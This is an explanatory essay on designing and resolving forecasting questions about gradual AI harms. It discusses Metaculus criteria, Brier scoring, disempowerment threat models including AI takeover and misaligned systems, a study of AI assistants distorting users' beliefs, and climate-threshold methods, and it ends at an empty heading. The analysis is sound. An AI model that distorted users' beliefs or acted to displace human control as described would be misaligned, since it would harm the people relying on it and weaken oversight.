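# Resolving forecasting questions about gradual AI harms

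## Why gradual AI harms resist ordinary forecasting questions

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people can answer with a probability today and check against the facts later. Forecasting platforms and research groups put such questions to large numbers of people to estimate how likely an event is and, once enough outcomes are known, to learn whose probabilities to trust. The format works well for elections, rocket launches and monthly inflation figures, but badly for some of the harms that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI). These are gradual harms, which accumulate across many people and years with no single event to mark them. For example, workers might lose their place in the economy over twenty years, or officials might slide from making decisions to approving whatever a system recommends.

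### How a forecasting question works

Questions on Metaculus, an online platform that collects probabilities from thousands of forecasters and tracks their scores, usually take the form "Will X happen by date Y?", "When will X occur?" or "What will the value of X be by date Y?" Each question has an opening date and a closing date for forecasts, and an expected resolution date. The resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as each outcome, and the resolution source is the dataset, report or body used to determine the answer.

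Resolution is the decision on how a question turned out. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question, and they have two options besides Yes and No. They choose Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because reports conflict or a data source has vanished. They choose Annulled when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Nobody receives a score in either case.

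Platforms are strict about criteria because two careful readers may understand loose ones differently. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. If both readings are reasonable, one of the two forecasters gets a bad score without having made a mistake, and the pooled forecast is of little use because it averages answers to different questions. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, FutureSearch's guide to a forecasting tool, shows how a single loose verb can cause this with the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, with months between them.

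Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. Someone who could see the future perfectly should be able to settle the question without asking its author what the words meant. Even that person would have trouble settling "Will the US decline as a world power?", an example in *'Operationalizable' questions*, a guide for organizations that propose questions. The same is true of "When will the United States collapse?", which Metaculus gives as an example of a poor question. As a clearer alternative, Metaculus suggests asking what score the country will receive in the 2050 edition of *Freedom in the World*, a yearly rating of political rights and civil liberties.

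That alternative is clear, but it is a different question, because a country could lose thirty points without collapsing. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments about threats to humanity's survival, puts this trade-off between rigor and relevance first in a list of ten challenges. The standard advice, as in Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, is to rely on regularly published figures from a trustworthy body, think through the edge cases and write down a fallback. This is good advice, but it encourages question writers to ask about whatever a statistical office already counts.

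Once a question resolves, the simplest way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

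The formula also rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for its weighted forecast on questions that resolved in 2021, about what a forecaster would get by always giving 67% to the outcome that occurred.

Scoring a forecast requires an outcome recorded as 1 or 0. A harm that nobody can date, or that half the experts deny, cannot be recorded this way, so the forecasters never learn who was right.

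### Losing influence without a takeover

Disempowerment is the broadest gradual harm. It happens when people as a whole lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Four narrower harms can contribute to it or happen on their own. Oversight erodes when the people who nominally check AI systems no longer have the time, knowledge or authority to overrule them. Labor displacement is the loss of work or wages to machines. Epistemic damage is harm to public knowledge, such as a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Power concentrates when a few firms, officials or states start deciding matters that used to need wider consent.

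*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the best-known case for worrying about disempowerment without a machine revolt. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than deliberate steering. Labor has received around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it, so an economy that ignored human wants would have neither workers nor customers. A state needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders.

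If AI can do most human work better or more cheaply, people are no longer needed to do it. Firms that keep close human supervision lose ground to firms that don't, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. Workers stop receiving most of the income. States that live off taxes on AI profits have less reason to heed their citizens, much as oil states that barely tax their populations tend to be less answerable to them. Fixing one problem can also worsen another, since if the state hands out the proceeds of automation, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone.

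Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would be hard to miss, since people would struggle to meet basic needs. Under relative disempowerment, people may grow richer and the economy may look healthy by the usual measures while people's share of influence shrinks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a stricter definition for permanent disempowerment. Humanity must have lost both meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it, so handing decisions to machines does not qualify by itself.

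This is an argument about incentives, and its historical support is indirect, since even the oil states had human police. The argument had nonetheless reached a general audience by October 2026, through coverage such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) argues that such scenarios neglect how people would respond. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that increases risk, and depict a society that slides into catastrophe with hardly any resistance. He cites historical examples of resistance ranging from the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the US screenwriters who bargained over AI in 2023. He expects reversals and open conflict, with different paths in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ. The belief that overwhelming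 AI is near might be enough to provoke a reaction that could redirect the technology before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

Jedlička notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, so his examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, and they fear that AI-run security forces would suppress it. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for an extended period before unrest erupts. His point still matters for question writers, because criteria that assume one smooth, worldwide decline will fail at the first reversal or average out the countries where things went differently.

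*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that states may well lose interest in citizens whose labor has no value, and that power may concentrate as a result. But it doubts that the people at the top of governments and AI companies would lose power too, unless the AI systems were misaligned, pursuing aims their developers never intended. If that is right, forecasters need one question about whether everyone loses influence and another about whether most people lose it to a few others.

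### Five obstacles

Anyone who wants a probability for these harms runs into five problems. They are separate, and a harm can have one without the others.

The question "When will people lose control of economic policy?" has no specific date as its answer if the loss is gradual. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path in which dependence accumulates without a decisive incident. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about armed forces, where small losses of human control might escape notice until people had already ceded authority. When an event's timing is vague, Metaculus defaults to the midpoint of the period, so an event in January counts as January 15. But that default requires a period with a definite start and end, which a gradual loss of control may lack.

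Gradual AI harms have no agreed threshold. If labor's share of US output slid from 60% to 50%, some readers would see disempowerment and others a bad decade for workers. Kulveit and colleagues count the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as the capability of AI systems minus society's capacity to control them, but warn that neither quantity has an agreed scale.

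A vague threshold biases the answer. Metaculus cautions that a heavy burden of proof makes a yes/no question more likely to resolve No. "Will AI have disempowered humanity by 2040?" would probably resolve No in most worlds where anyone was still resolving questions. Forecasters who anticipated this would give low probabilities for reasons unrelated to the risk.

**No view of the world without AI.** If unemployment jumps in a year that brings both new AI systems and a recession, the headline rate will not show how much each contributed. Attribution, or deciding how much of a change AI caused, is difficult even with excellent data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, which both lead authors listed as their affiliation. It looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make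 value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, distortion of a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Moderate and severe cases in conversations where users left feedback became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The timing fits the release of two new Claude models, but it would also fit a change in who sends feedback or how much users trust AI. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

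Forecasting platforms let people compare possible worlds with a conditional pair, which consists of one forecast that applies if a condition comes true and another that applies if it does not. But Metaculus annuls the forecast whose condition was not met, so a forecast about a world without AI would never be scored.

**People can disagree about whether a change is harmful.** If a finance ministry lets an AI system draft its budget and the budget improves, it is unclear whether the public has lost anything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI that reliably serves human aims could be a very good outcome, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. Users and researchers can also disagree. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, yet some users who had sent messages drafted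 by the AI later regretted them. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing power. Sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are no worse off on the paper's definition.

Some risks become visible only after a technology is entrenched. Jedlička's example is fossil fuels, which societies had built themselves around before they understood the effect on the climate. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve strictly, according to *Improving judgments of existential risk*, and by then it may be too late to act on the answers. A question with a 2035 deadline could also resolve No, correctly on the evidence available in 2035, and look wrong by 2045. Metaculus may re-resolve a question if the first decision was an error given the information available at the time, but that would not obviously cover a harm that nobody could yet see.

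### Events, states and rates of change

Some of the difficulty comes from writing the wrong kind of question, since a question can ask about an event, a state, or a rate of change. An event happens at a moment. For example, Metaculus asked when the World Health Organization would next declare an international health emergency, and the question resolved to July 23, 2022, the day of the declaration. A state is a condition that holds at a given time or throughout a period, as in "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?", which resolved No. A rate of change is how fast something changes, like the annualized growth of US consumer prices.

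Questions about events, states and rates need different criteria. A question about an event needs a definition of the event and somebody who will announce it. A question about a state needs a level, a source and a time of measurement. A question about a rate needs two measurements and a baseline, meaning the past period or level to measure the change against.

Suppose labor's share of output falls from 60% in 2026 by half a point every year. The event question "Will the government declare an AI employment emergency by 2036?" would probably resolve No. The state question "Will labor's share be below 50% in 2036?" would also resolve No, since the share would be 55%. But "Will labor's share fall by at least four points between 2026 and 2036?" would resolve Yes. The decline is the same in all three cases, but a reader who saw only the first two questions would conclude that little had happened.

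The rate question also has a weakness, because it would resolve No in a society where the harm was already complete and the measure could fall no further. Someone writing questions about a gradual harm will usually want both a state question and a rate question, along with event questions about the laws or official findings that might follow.

### The designs available

A question writer who meets these obstacles can drop the subject, which is one way question sets come to omit harms, or change the question's design. An indicator question replaces the harm with a measurable sign of it, such as the AI share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking. A threshold question resolves yes if an indicator, or an index that combines several, passes a stated value. In a panel-judged question, named or pre-defined judges decide the outcome, much as Metaculus assigns a "Resolution Council"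 to questions it considers especially important. Graded resolution settles a question at a value between 0 and 1, so a harm can count as partly realized. Some scoring methods need no outcome because they compare forecasts with each other.

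## Breaking a broad harm into observable indicators

Turning a broad harm into indicators takes five steps. The writer states the harm in one sentence, lists what people would see if it were happening, checks whether each sign changes as the harm does, finds someone who will publish the numbers, and decides how to combine the signs into one answer. Writers who skip the first step and begin with the available data usually redefine the harm to fit the data. Disempowerment is an example of how each step works and can fail.

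### Stating the harm in one sentence

A question writer can't check whether "humanity loses control" without a more specific definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity, unlike a coordinated group, has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives. Control at this scale therefore has to mean a looser, collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape the future. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence). They call this shorthand, because placing a society on the scale requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A single number also doesn't show how influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still contest.

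A question writer has to define the harm in a sentence that says who loses influence and over what. One version would be: "Adults in a given country are less able than in 2025 to change the decisions that governments and large firms make about them, because AI systems now make or shape those decisions." This doesn't cover whether leaders are losing influence too, or whether people are losing influence over the long-term future. Someone more worried about culture would need a different sentence and different indicators.

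### Listing the signs and testing them

Kulveit and colleagues offer a starting list of indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people. For culture, they would track the share of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become, and changes in how culture passes between people. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. They also suggest tracking the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic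 mechanisms still change outcomes.

They concede that measurement is hard partly because a civilization has no outside reference point. A hospital can compare its error rate with those of other hospitals, but there is no civilization without AI to compare ours with. Also, no one publishes figures for many of these quantities. National accounts, for example, divide income between labor and capital but have no line for AI.

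Question writers then have to check whether each sign could change without the harm, and whether it could stay the same despite the harm. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute built both checks into its procedure for writing questions. The institute's writers drafted several versions of each question and imagined cases where each version would wrongly resolve yes or no. They also compared how much of the original idea each version kept, how practical it would be to resolve, and how much effort it would require from forecasters. The table applies the two checks to some of the signs above and to one more.

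| Sign | How it could move without the harm | How it could stay still despite the harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | AI firms earn more, but citizens still tax and regulate them effectively | Firms keep human staff who approve whatever the AI proposes |
| Share of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates | People use AI to make what they would have made anyway | People create everything, but an AI system picks what anyone sees |
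| Complexity of legislation | Lawmakers add detail for ordinary reasons, such as a new tax | Laws stay short and give AI-run agencies wide discretion |
| Number of reported administrative failures | Journalists get better access to records | Failures stop reaching the public |

The final entry in the table comes from *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), which draws on the institutional history of imperial China to describe a gradual hollowing out of sovereignty. When AI systems support an administration's decisions, failures can become less visible and harder to contest politically even though the underlying risk has not fallen. A drop in the number of scandals could then be mistaken for an improvement. Counts of formal rights have a similar weakness, since Sienicki and Sienicki point out that formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone. In that case, the number of elections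 would not change.

### A measurement from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues followed most of these steps in what they describe as the first large-scale analysis of disempowerment patterns in real use of AI assistants. They studied a narrower harm, the distortion of one person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Chat transcripts rarely show someone's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, they rated it mild when the assistant let a wrong statistic pass and severe when it confirmed a delusion.

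The 1.5 million conversations took place between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would mean about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found such evidence for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but found none for value judgments. They treat these figures as likely lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

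The overall rate fails the first test because it can change when the harm doesn't. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. Suppose the rate were 8% for personal conversations and 1% for all others. If personal conversations then grew from 10% to 20% of the total, the overall rate would rise from 1.7% to 2.4% without any kind of conversation becoming riskier. In the feedback data that showed a rise over time, Sharma and colleagues found that rates had also risen within the high-risk subjects, so a changing mix of subjects cannot explain the whole rise.

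These numbers would also be hard to use for resolving a forecasting question. Opus 4.5's severity ratings were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Severe cases are so rare that a modest number of such errors could badly distort their measured rate. The researchers themselves warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates. A repeat study with a newer model as the judge might find a different rate just because the judge had changed. Rating the old conversations again with the new model would reveal this, but Claude.ai keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. The researchers did publish their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could run the same measurement on their own users.

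Even a flawless version of Sharma and colleagues' measure would cover only part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues count people as empowered if they see the world accurately and act on their own values, even when the world does not go the way they want. A society whose people met that standard but had no say in what happened could therefore score zero for disempowerment.

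### The administrative disempowerment question

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a question that comes closer to the sentence about governments and firms. It came out of an interview in which an expert imagined a "warning shot" where AI takes away many people's control over their own lives in some administrative domain, for example through a blacklist. The question resolves yes if at least one of five events happens by 2030.

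| What AI systems would have to do | Share affected | Minimum duration | Precedent the question writers cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze financial assets | 1% of a country's population, or domestic entities' assets worth 0.5% of GDP | 1 year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020; Chinese banks froze over $5 billion for at least nine months in 2022 |
| Stop citizens of a liberal democracy from voting in a national election, or throw out their votes | 5% of voting-age citizens | None | Felony convictions disenfranchise about 2.5% of the US voting-age population |
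| Restrict movement, through travel bans or revoked documents | Over 3% of residents | 3 months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016 |
| Restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts or functions of it | Over 10% of the population | 3 months | None |
| Legally restrict access to certain housing or jobs | Over 5% of citizens | 1 year | About 0.2% of the US population is on a sex offender registry |

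The question is much easier to resolve than "Will AI disempower people by 2030?" Every trigger has a number, four of the five have a duration, and most concern restrictions that would leave records and complaints. But the thresholds are uneven when compared with the precedents. The voting threshold is only twice the share of Americans who cannot vote because of a conviction, while the movement threshold is over 100 times the size of the No Fly List relative to the US population. If each frozen British account had belonged to a different person, the freezes would have affected about 1.2% of the population, and that year would have fallen short of a yes mainly because of duration and the role of AI. The question also has no minimum population, so freezing the assets of 100 people for a year would be enough in a country of 10,000.

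The criteria's weak point is the phrase "AI systems are responsible", because they define neither "AI system" nor "responsible". Suppose a bank's fraud software flags an account and a clerk, following bank policy, confirms the freeze without looking into it. Some readers would hold the software responsible and others the bank. Or suppose a parliament bars children from social media and the platforms enforce the ban with software that estimates age from faces. If children make up more than a tenth of the population, the internet trigger would be met under one reading, even though elected politicians made the decision.

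McCaslin and colleagues use a better test in another of their questions. Their definition of extinction caused by AI includes events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI. Under this test, the social media ban would not count, since the platforms could have enforced it by checking identity papers. The bank freeze would count if nobody would have noticed the account without the software. Someone would still have to judge what would have happened without AI, but both readers would be answering the same question.

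Small edits to the text changed the question too. The version on the prediction market Manifold, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, requires "credible sources" to report the event, which helps establish the facts but doesn't define "responsible". It also drops a clause that limited the asset trigger to systems deployed or contracted by someone within the country. A foreign cyberattack using AI that locked people out of their savings could therefore count on Manifold but not under the original question.

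Forecasts for these nearly identical questions varied widely. In the original study, eight superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) averaged 16%, and five AI experts averaged 37%. The Metaculus question with the same title stood at 7.9% with 16 forecasters, and the Manifold question at 34% after very little trading. These groups are too small to show whether people disagreed about the future or about the wording.

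### Does it measure what people mean by disempowerment?

A commenter on Manifold objected that the criteria are far from what most people would understand by "administrative disempowerment", which sounded more like an AI taking over a national government. Part of the problem is that "disempowerment" has several established meanings. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), it results from AI systems seizing power. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes people voluntarily giving AI systems more and more power. The LessWrong essay *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* uses the term for any loss of causal influence over decisions, even when the influence passes to other people.

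The commenter is right about the title, but the expert had something narrower in mind, and the criteria keep much of it. They omit the expert's conditions that the lockout causes significant harm and that the response to it is insufficient. McCaslin and colleagues let their writers remove elements that made a question too likely or too unlikely to be informative, and "insufficient" would have been hard to judge. Without those conditions, a freeze that a government reversed after 13 months with full compensation would still resolve the question yes.

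The opposite error matters more for gradual harm. If ministers let AI systems draft every budget and followed the drafts without question, nobody would lose a bank account or a vote, and none of the five triggers would be met. A no in 2030 would therefore be little evidence about the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A yes would be real evidence that AI had become an instrument of exclusion, though perhaps one that a government firmly controlled. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) presents the question as one of four informative near-term indicators of AI-caused extinction, and such an early warning can be useful without capturing the whole harm. A title such as "Will AI systems lock large numbers of people out of basic services by 2030?" would have avoided most of the confusion.

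### Combining the signs

The question uses an "any one" rule, so one of its five signs is enough. Other common rules require all the signs or a minimum number of them, or average them into an index weighted by assigned importance. The choice of rule can change how the question resolves. For example, AI systems in one country in 2029 might have frozen the assets of 1.4% of the population, blocked 4.5% of voters, restricted the movement of 2.7% of residents, limited internet access for 9.5% of people, and shut 1% of citizens out of certain jobs, all for long enough to count. These figures are 140%, 90%, 90%, 95% and 20% of their respective thresholds.

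Under the "any one" rule, the question resolves yes because of the frozen assets. If the rule required two or more indicators, it would resolve no. An index that weights the five equally comes to 87%, so the question resolves no if the index has to reach 100%. If frozen assets carry half the weight and the other four share the rest equally, the index comes to 107% and the question resolves yes. Unlike the other rules, an index counts near misses, but its weights are judgments about what matters, so the question writer must publish them before forecasting starts. An index can also miss a serious problem in one area if results in another are good.

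The rules also lead to different mistakes. Suppose five independent signs each appear 70% of the time when the harm is real and 5% of the time when it is not.

| Rule | Chance of yes when the harm is absent | Chance of yes when the harm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | 99.8% |
| At least two | 2% | 97% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 84% |
| All five | Almost 0% | 17% |

With these numbers, requiring two signs removes most of the false alarms and misses few real cases. That advantage depends on the signs being independent. If all five always appeared together, every rule would have a 5% false alarm rate and catch 70% of real cases, so the extra signs would add nothing. Five signs that all jump in a recession are close to being one sign, so a question writer gains more from choosing signs whose errors have different causes than from making the list longer.

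An "any one" rule also makes a forecast harder to interpret. If the five triggers in the Institute's question were equally likely and independent, the superforecasters' 16% forecast would imply about a 3.4% chance for each. A yes resolution would not show which trigger had been met unless each trigger also had its own question.

Less obviously, a mixed rule can be met without the harm it was written to capture. Another expert told the Institute's interviewers about powerful AI systems wrecking institutions such as democracy. The resulting question required a highly capable AI system to exist by 2030 and at least one of five social declines to occur. One was a net movement of two million people from democratic to autocratic rule, according to V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on democracy. AI did not have to cause the decline. A coup in one small country could meet the social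 condition, and the question would then depend almost entirely on whether the AI system existed. Requiring two of the five declines would make that less likely, and requiring evidence that AI contributed to them would bring the question back to the expert's concern.

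## Setting a threshold, with global warming as the precedent

Even with a good index, a question writer needs a rule for deciding when the index has passed the threshold. An index that rises slowly, with yearly ups and downs, can cross the threshold several times, and the rule has to specify which crossing counts. Climate scientists have the same problem with the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and question writers can borrow much of their solution.

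### A limit without a definition

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly 200 countries committed to pursue efforts to keep warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, but they did not agree on how to measure it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather and climate agency, acknowledged this in *2024 is on track to be hottest year on record* (2024). The WMO interprets the limit as applying to an extended period, typically decades or longer.

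A single year's temperature is a poor guide to long-term warming because some influences on it are temporary. El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, can lift the global average for a year or so. The world was 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level in 2024 and 1.43°C above it in 2025, according to WMO figures in a Korean news report (Jeong, 2026). The drop did not mean that the climate had begun to cool.

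The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel, deals with this by averaging. It treats the mean temperature of 1850–1900 as the pre-industrial level, finds the first 20-year period whose average reaches a given level of warming, and dates the crossing to the midpoint of that period. The date is reliable, but it can't be confirmed until about ten years after the crossing. By this method the world passed 1.0°C in 2011, which was confirmed only in 2021.

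### Filling in the missing decade

In *Approaching 1.5°C* (2023), Betts, Belcher and colleagues propose a way to shorten the wait. They average warming over the 20 years centred on the present, using observations for the last ten years and projections for the next ten. They wanted a measure that identifies a crossing without delay and matches the IPCC's definition, because a different definition could make the world seem to reach 1.5°C earlier or later than projected. They also compare their measure with others and show the drawbacks of each.

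| Measure | Year it gives for passing 1.0°C | Delay in knowing | Warming it gave in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 20 years | 2011 | 10 years | 1.03°C |
| Average of the last 10 years | 2012 | 5 years | 1.15°C |
| End point of a 30-year trend line | 2013 | None | 1.23°C |
| Estimated warming caused by humans | 2012 | None | 1.26°C |
| Ten observed years plus ten forecast years | 2011 | None | 1.31°C |

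The first two figures for 2022 are low because a trailing average reflects warming at the middle of its period, which was years earlier. The last figure depends on the projections used. When Betts and colleagues replaced the WMO forecast with British climate projections, the figure was between 1.23°C and 1.25°C, depending on assumed emissions.

Climate science's version of attribution is estimating how much warming humans caused. Betts and colleagues reject this measure for this purpose because damage depends on the actual temperature, whatever caused it. One argument for using it is that the UN climate convention's temperature goal covers only human-induced change. Questions about AI harms involve the same choice between counting the whole change and counting only the part that AI caused. An estimate of that part can be much less certain than a measurement of the whole. For example, the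 range for human-induced warming in 2022 was 1.0°C to 1.6°C.

### What a first year above the line shows

2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5°C of warming, and two studies published in 2025 examined what that implied about the long-term average. In *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within…*, Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler first looked at thresholds the world had already crossed: 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0°C. The first single year above each threshold always fell within the first 20-year period that averaged that level. They then tested 1.5°C in climate models. Under a scenario close to current policies, the first year above 1.5°C fell within the corresponding 20-year period in all 26 models. With stringent emission cuts, it did so in about 75% of models.

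This is because the trend is strong compared with the scatter. Temperatures have been rising by about 0.026°C a year, and individual years typically stray from the trend by about 0.084°C, or roughly three years' worth of warming. An unusually hot year therefore can't get far ahead of the average. If warming slowed to 0.005°C a year after the first hot year, the chance that that year fell inside the period would drop to about 50%. Bevacqua and colleagues also stress that the crossing comes at the midpoint of the period, ten years after it begins.

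Cannon (2025), in *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach*, used a stricter sign, the 12 consecutive months at or above 1.5°C that ended in June 2024. In his model simulations, the long-term average had usually crossed 1.5°C before such a run occurred. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, summarized his result as a 60% to 80% probability that the average had already crossed 1.5°C. Cannon warns that the models may leave out causes of the recent heat, such as the 2022 Tonga eruption and new limits on ship pollution.

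Jackson, Schleussner and colleagues (2024) looked for a stronger signal in *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds*. They found that a single year above 1.5°C could come up to 12 years before the long-term crossing, but that under current policies, three such years would make it very likely that human-induced warming had reached 1.5°C.

### The position in late 2026

WMO set up a team of about ten experts in 2024 to find a single way of monitoring current warming. The team's preliminary estimate for that year was between 1.34°C and 1.41°C, according to Scientific American's *How Will Climate Scientists Know When the World Gets to the 1.5 C Mark?* Betts, a member of the team, told E&E News that the aim was to avoid some people saying the world has reached 1.5°C while others say it hasn't. In May 2026, WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead*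 still described the Paris levels only as "typically assessed over 20 years".

Insurance Journal's *2025 Among World's Three Hottest Years on Record* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put long-term warming at about 1.4°C and said it could pass 1.5°C before 2030. This seems to conflict with Cannon's result, and settling the matter will take more years of data.

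On November 6, 2026, the EU's Copernicus climate service said 2026 was virtually certain to be the second calendar year above 1.5°C, which would make it the second of the three years that Jackson and colleagues' rule requires. Copernicus also expected the average for 2023–2026 to exceed 1.5°C, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026).

WMO's figures could lead to a different answer for those four years. WMO puts 2023 at 1.46°C, 2024 at 1.55°C and 2025 at 1.43°C, so 2026 would have to finish at 1.56°C for the four to average 1.5°C. That would exceed the 2024 record, and Copernicus gave 2026 about a 20% chance of matching or exceeding that record in its own data. A forecasting question about the four-year average could therefore resolve yes on one reputable source and no on another.

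### How often a simple rule goes wrong

A hypothetical index shows how much the rule matters. Its underlying value starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 points a year, so it reaches a threshold of 5 in year 10. Each year's published figure includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so about a third of the figures will be more than a point from the underlying value.

The simplest rule resolves the question yes in the first year that the published figure is above 5. In year 9, the underlying value is 4.5, so noise of more than 0.5 puts the published figure above 5, which happens 31% of the time. In year 8, the noise has to exceed 1 (16%), and in year 7 it has to exceed 1.5 (7%). The chance that the figure stays below 5 in all of the first nine years is 0.69 × 0.84 × 0.93 × 0.98 and so on, or about 53%, so the question resolves yes too early about 47% of the time.

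| Rule | Chance of a yes before year 10 | Typical year of the yes |
|---|---|---|
| First year above 5 | 47% | 10 |
| First year above 6 (a one-point margin) | 10% | 12 |
| Third separate year above 5 | 0.5% | 12 |
| Average of the last five years above 5 | Under 0.1% | 12 |
| Centred 20-year average above 5 | Almost 0% | 20 |

The five-year average is centred two years back, so it crosses the threshold in about year 12. Averaging five years also cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.45. The centred 20-year average correctly dates the crossing to year 10, but it needs data through year 20. In this example, waiting two years removes nearly all the false alarms, and waiting another eight mostly makes the date more accurate.

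Real indicators can be worse than this. With the trend and scatter that Bevacqua and colleagues use for temperature, the same calculation gives about a 70% chance that the first year above the line comes early. Assuming independent noise also makes the averages look more reliable than they are. If a recession pushes an index up for three years in a row, a five-year average will contain most of the effect.

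### A checklist for an AI threshold

Criteria for a threshold question about a gradual AI harm should settle seven points.

1. The baseline, as an average over named years. The IPCC uses 51 years. If the baseline for the invented index were a single year that happened to come in one point too low, the index would appear to reach the line two years early.
2. The averaging window. It should be long enough to smooth out ordinary cycles and short enough for the answer to be useful. A trailing average of five years runs two years behind and one of ten years runs four and a half behind, so the criteria must also say whether the crossing date is the middle or the end of the window.
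3. The margin for noise, which is how far past the line the value must go. WMO attaches an uncertainty of 0.13°C either way to its yearly figures, which is about five years of warming at the recent rate. Its figure for January to September 2026, 1.47°C, was too close to 1.5°C to show which side of the line the true value was on.
4. Persistence, which is how long the value must stay past the line. A margin guards against errors and chance, but an El Niño or a recession really does change the world for a while. Jackson and colleagues' three separate years are one such rule. Requiring two five-year windows that don't overlap is stricter.
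5. The data vintage, meaning the edition of the data that counts. WMO had 2023 at 1.45°C in its report on 2024 and at 1.46°C in November 2026. It used six datasets for its 2024 update and nine in 2026. The makers of democracy indices also change past scores, sometimes years later.
6. A provisional verdict and a final one. The provisional verdict can use the trailing average available at the deadline, and the final one can use a centred average some years later. The criteria must say which one determines the scores, or the writer can ask two questions. They should also say what happens if the data stop, since a serious harm could take its own statistics with it.
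7. A rule for a series that is redefined.

For the invented index, with year 1 as 2026, the result might read as follows:

> This question resolves yes if the index's average for 2032–2036 is at least 5.5 points above its average for 2021–2025, and the index is at least 5 points above that earlier average in at least three of the years 2032–2036. Administrators use the edition current on July 1, 2037 and ignore later revisions. If the publisher changes the method, administrators use the old series for as long as the publisher continues it, and then the publisher's own conversion. If there is no conversion, they annul the question.

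This is longer than "Will the index pass 5 by 2036?", but two strangers could apply it in 2037 and get the same answer.

### When the question behind the number changes

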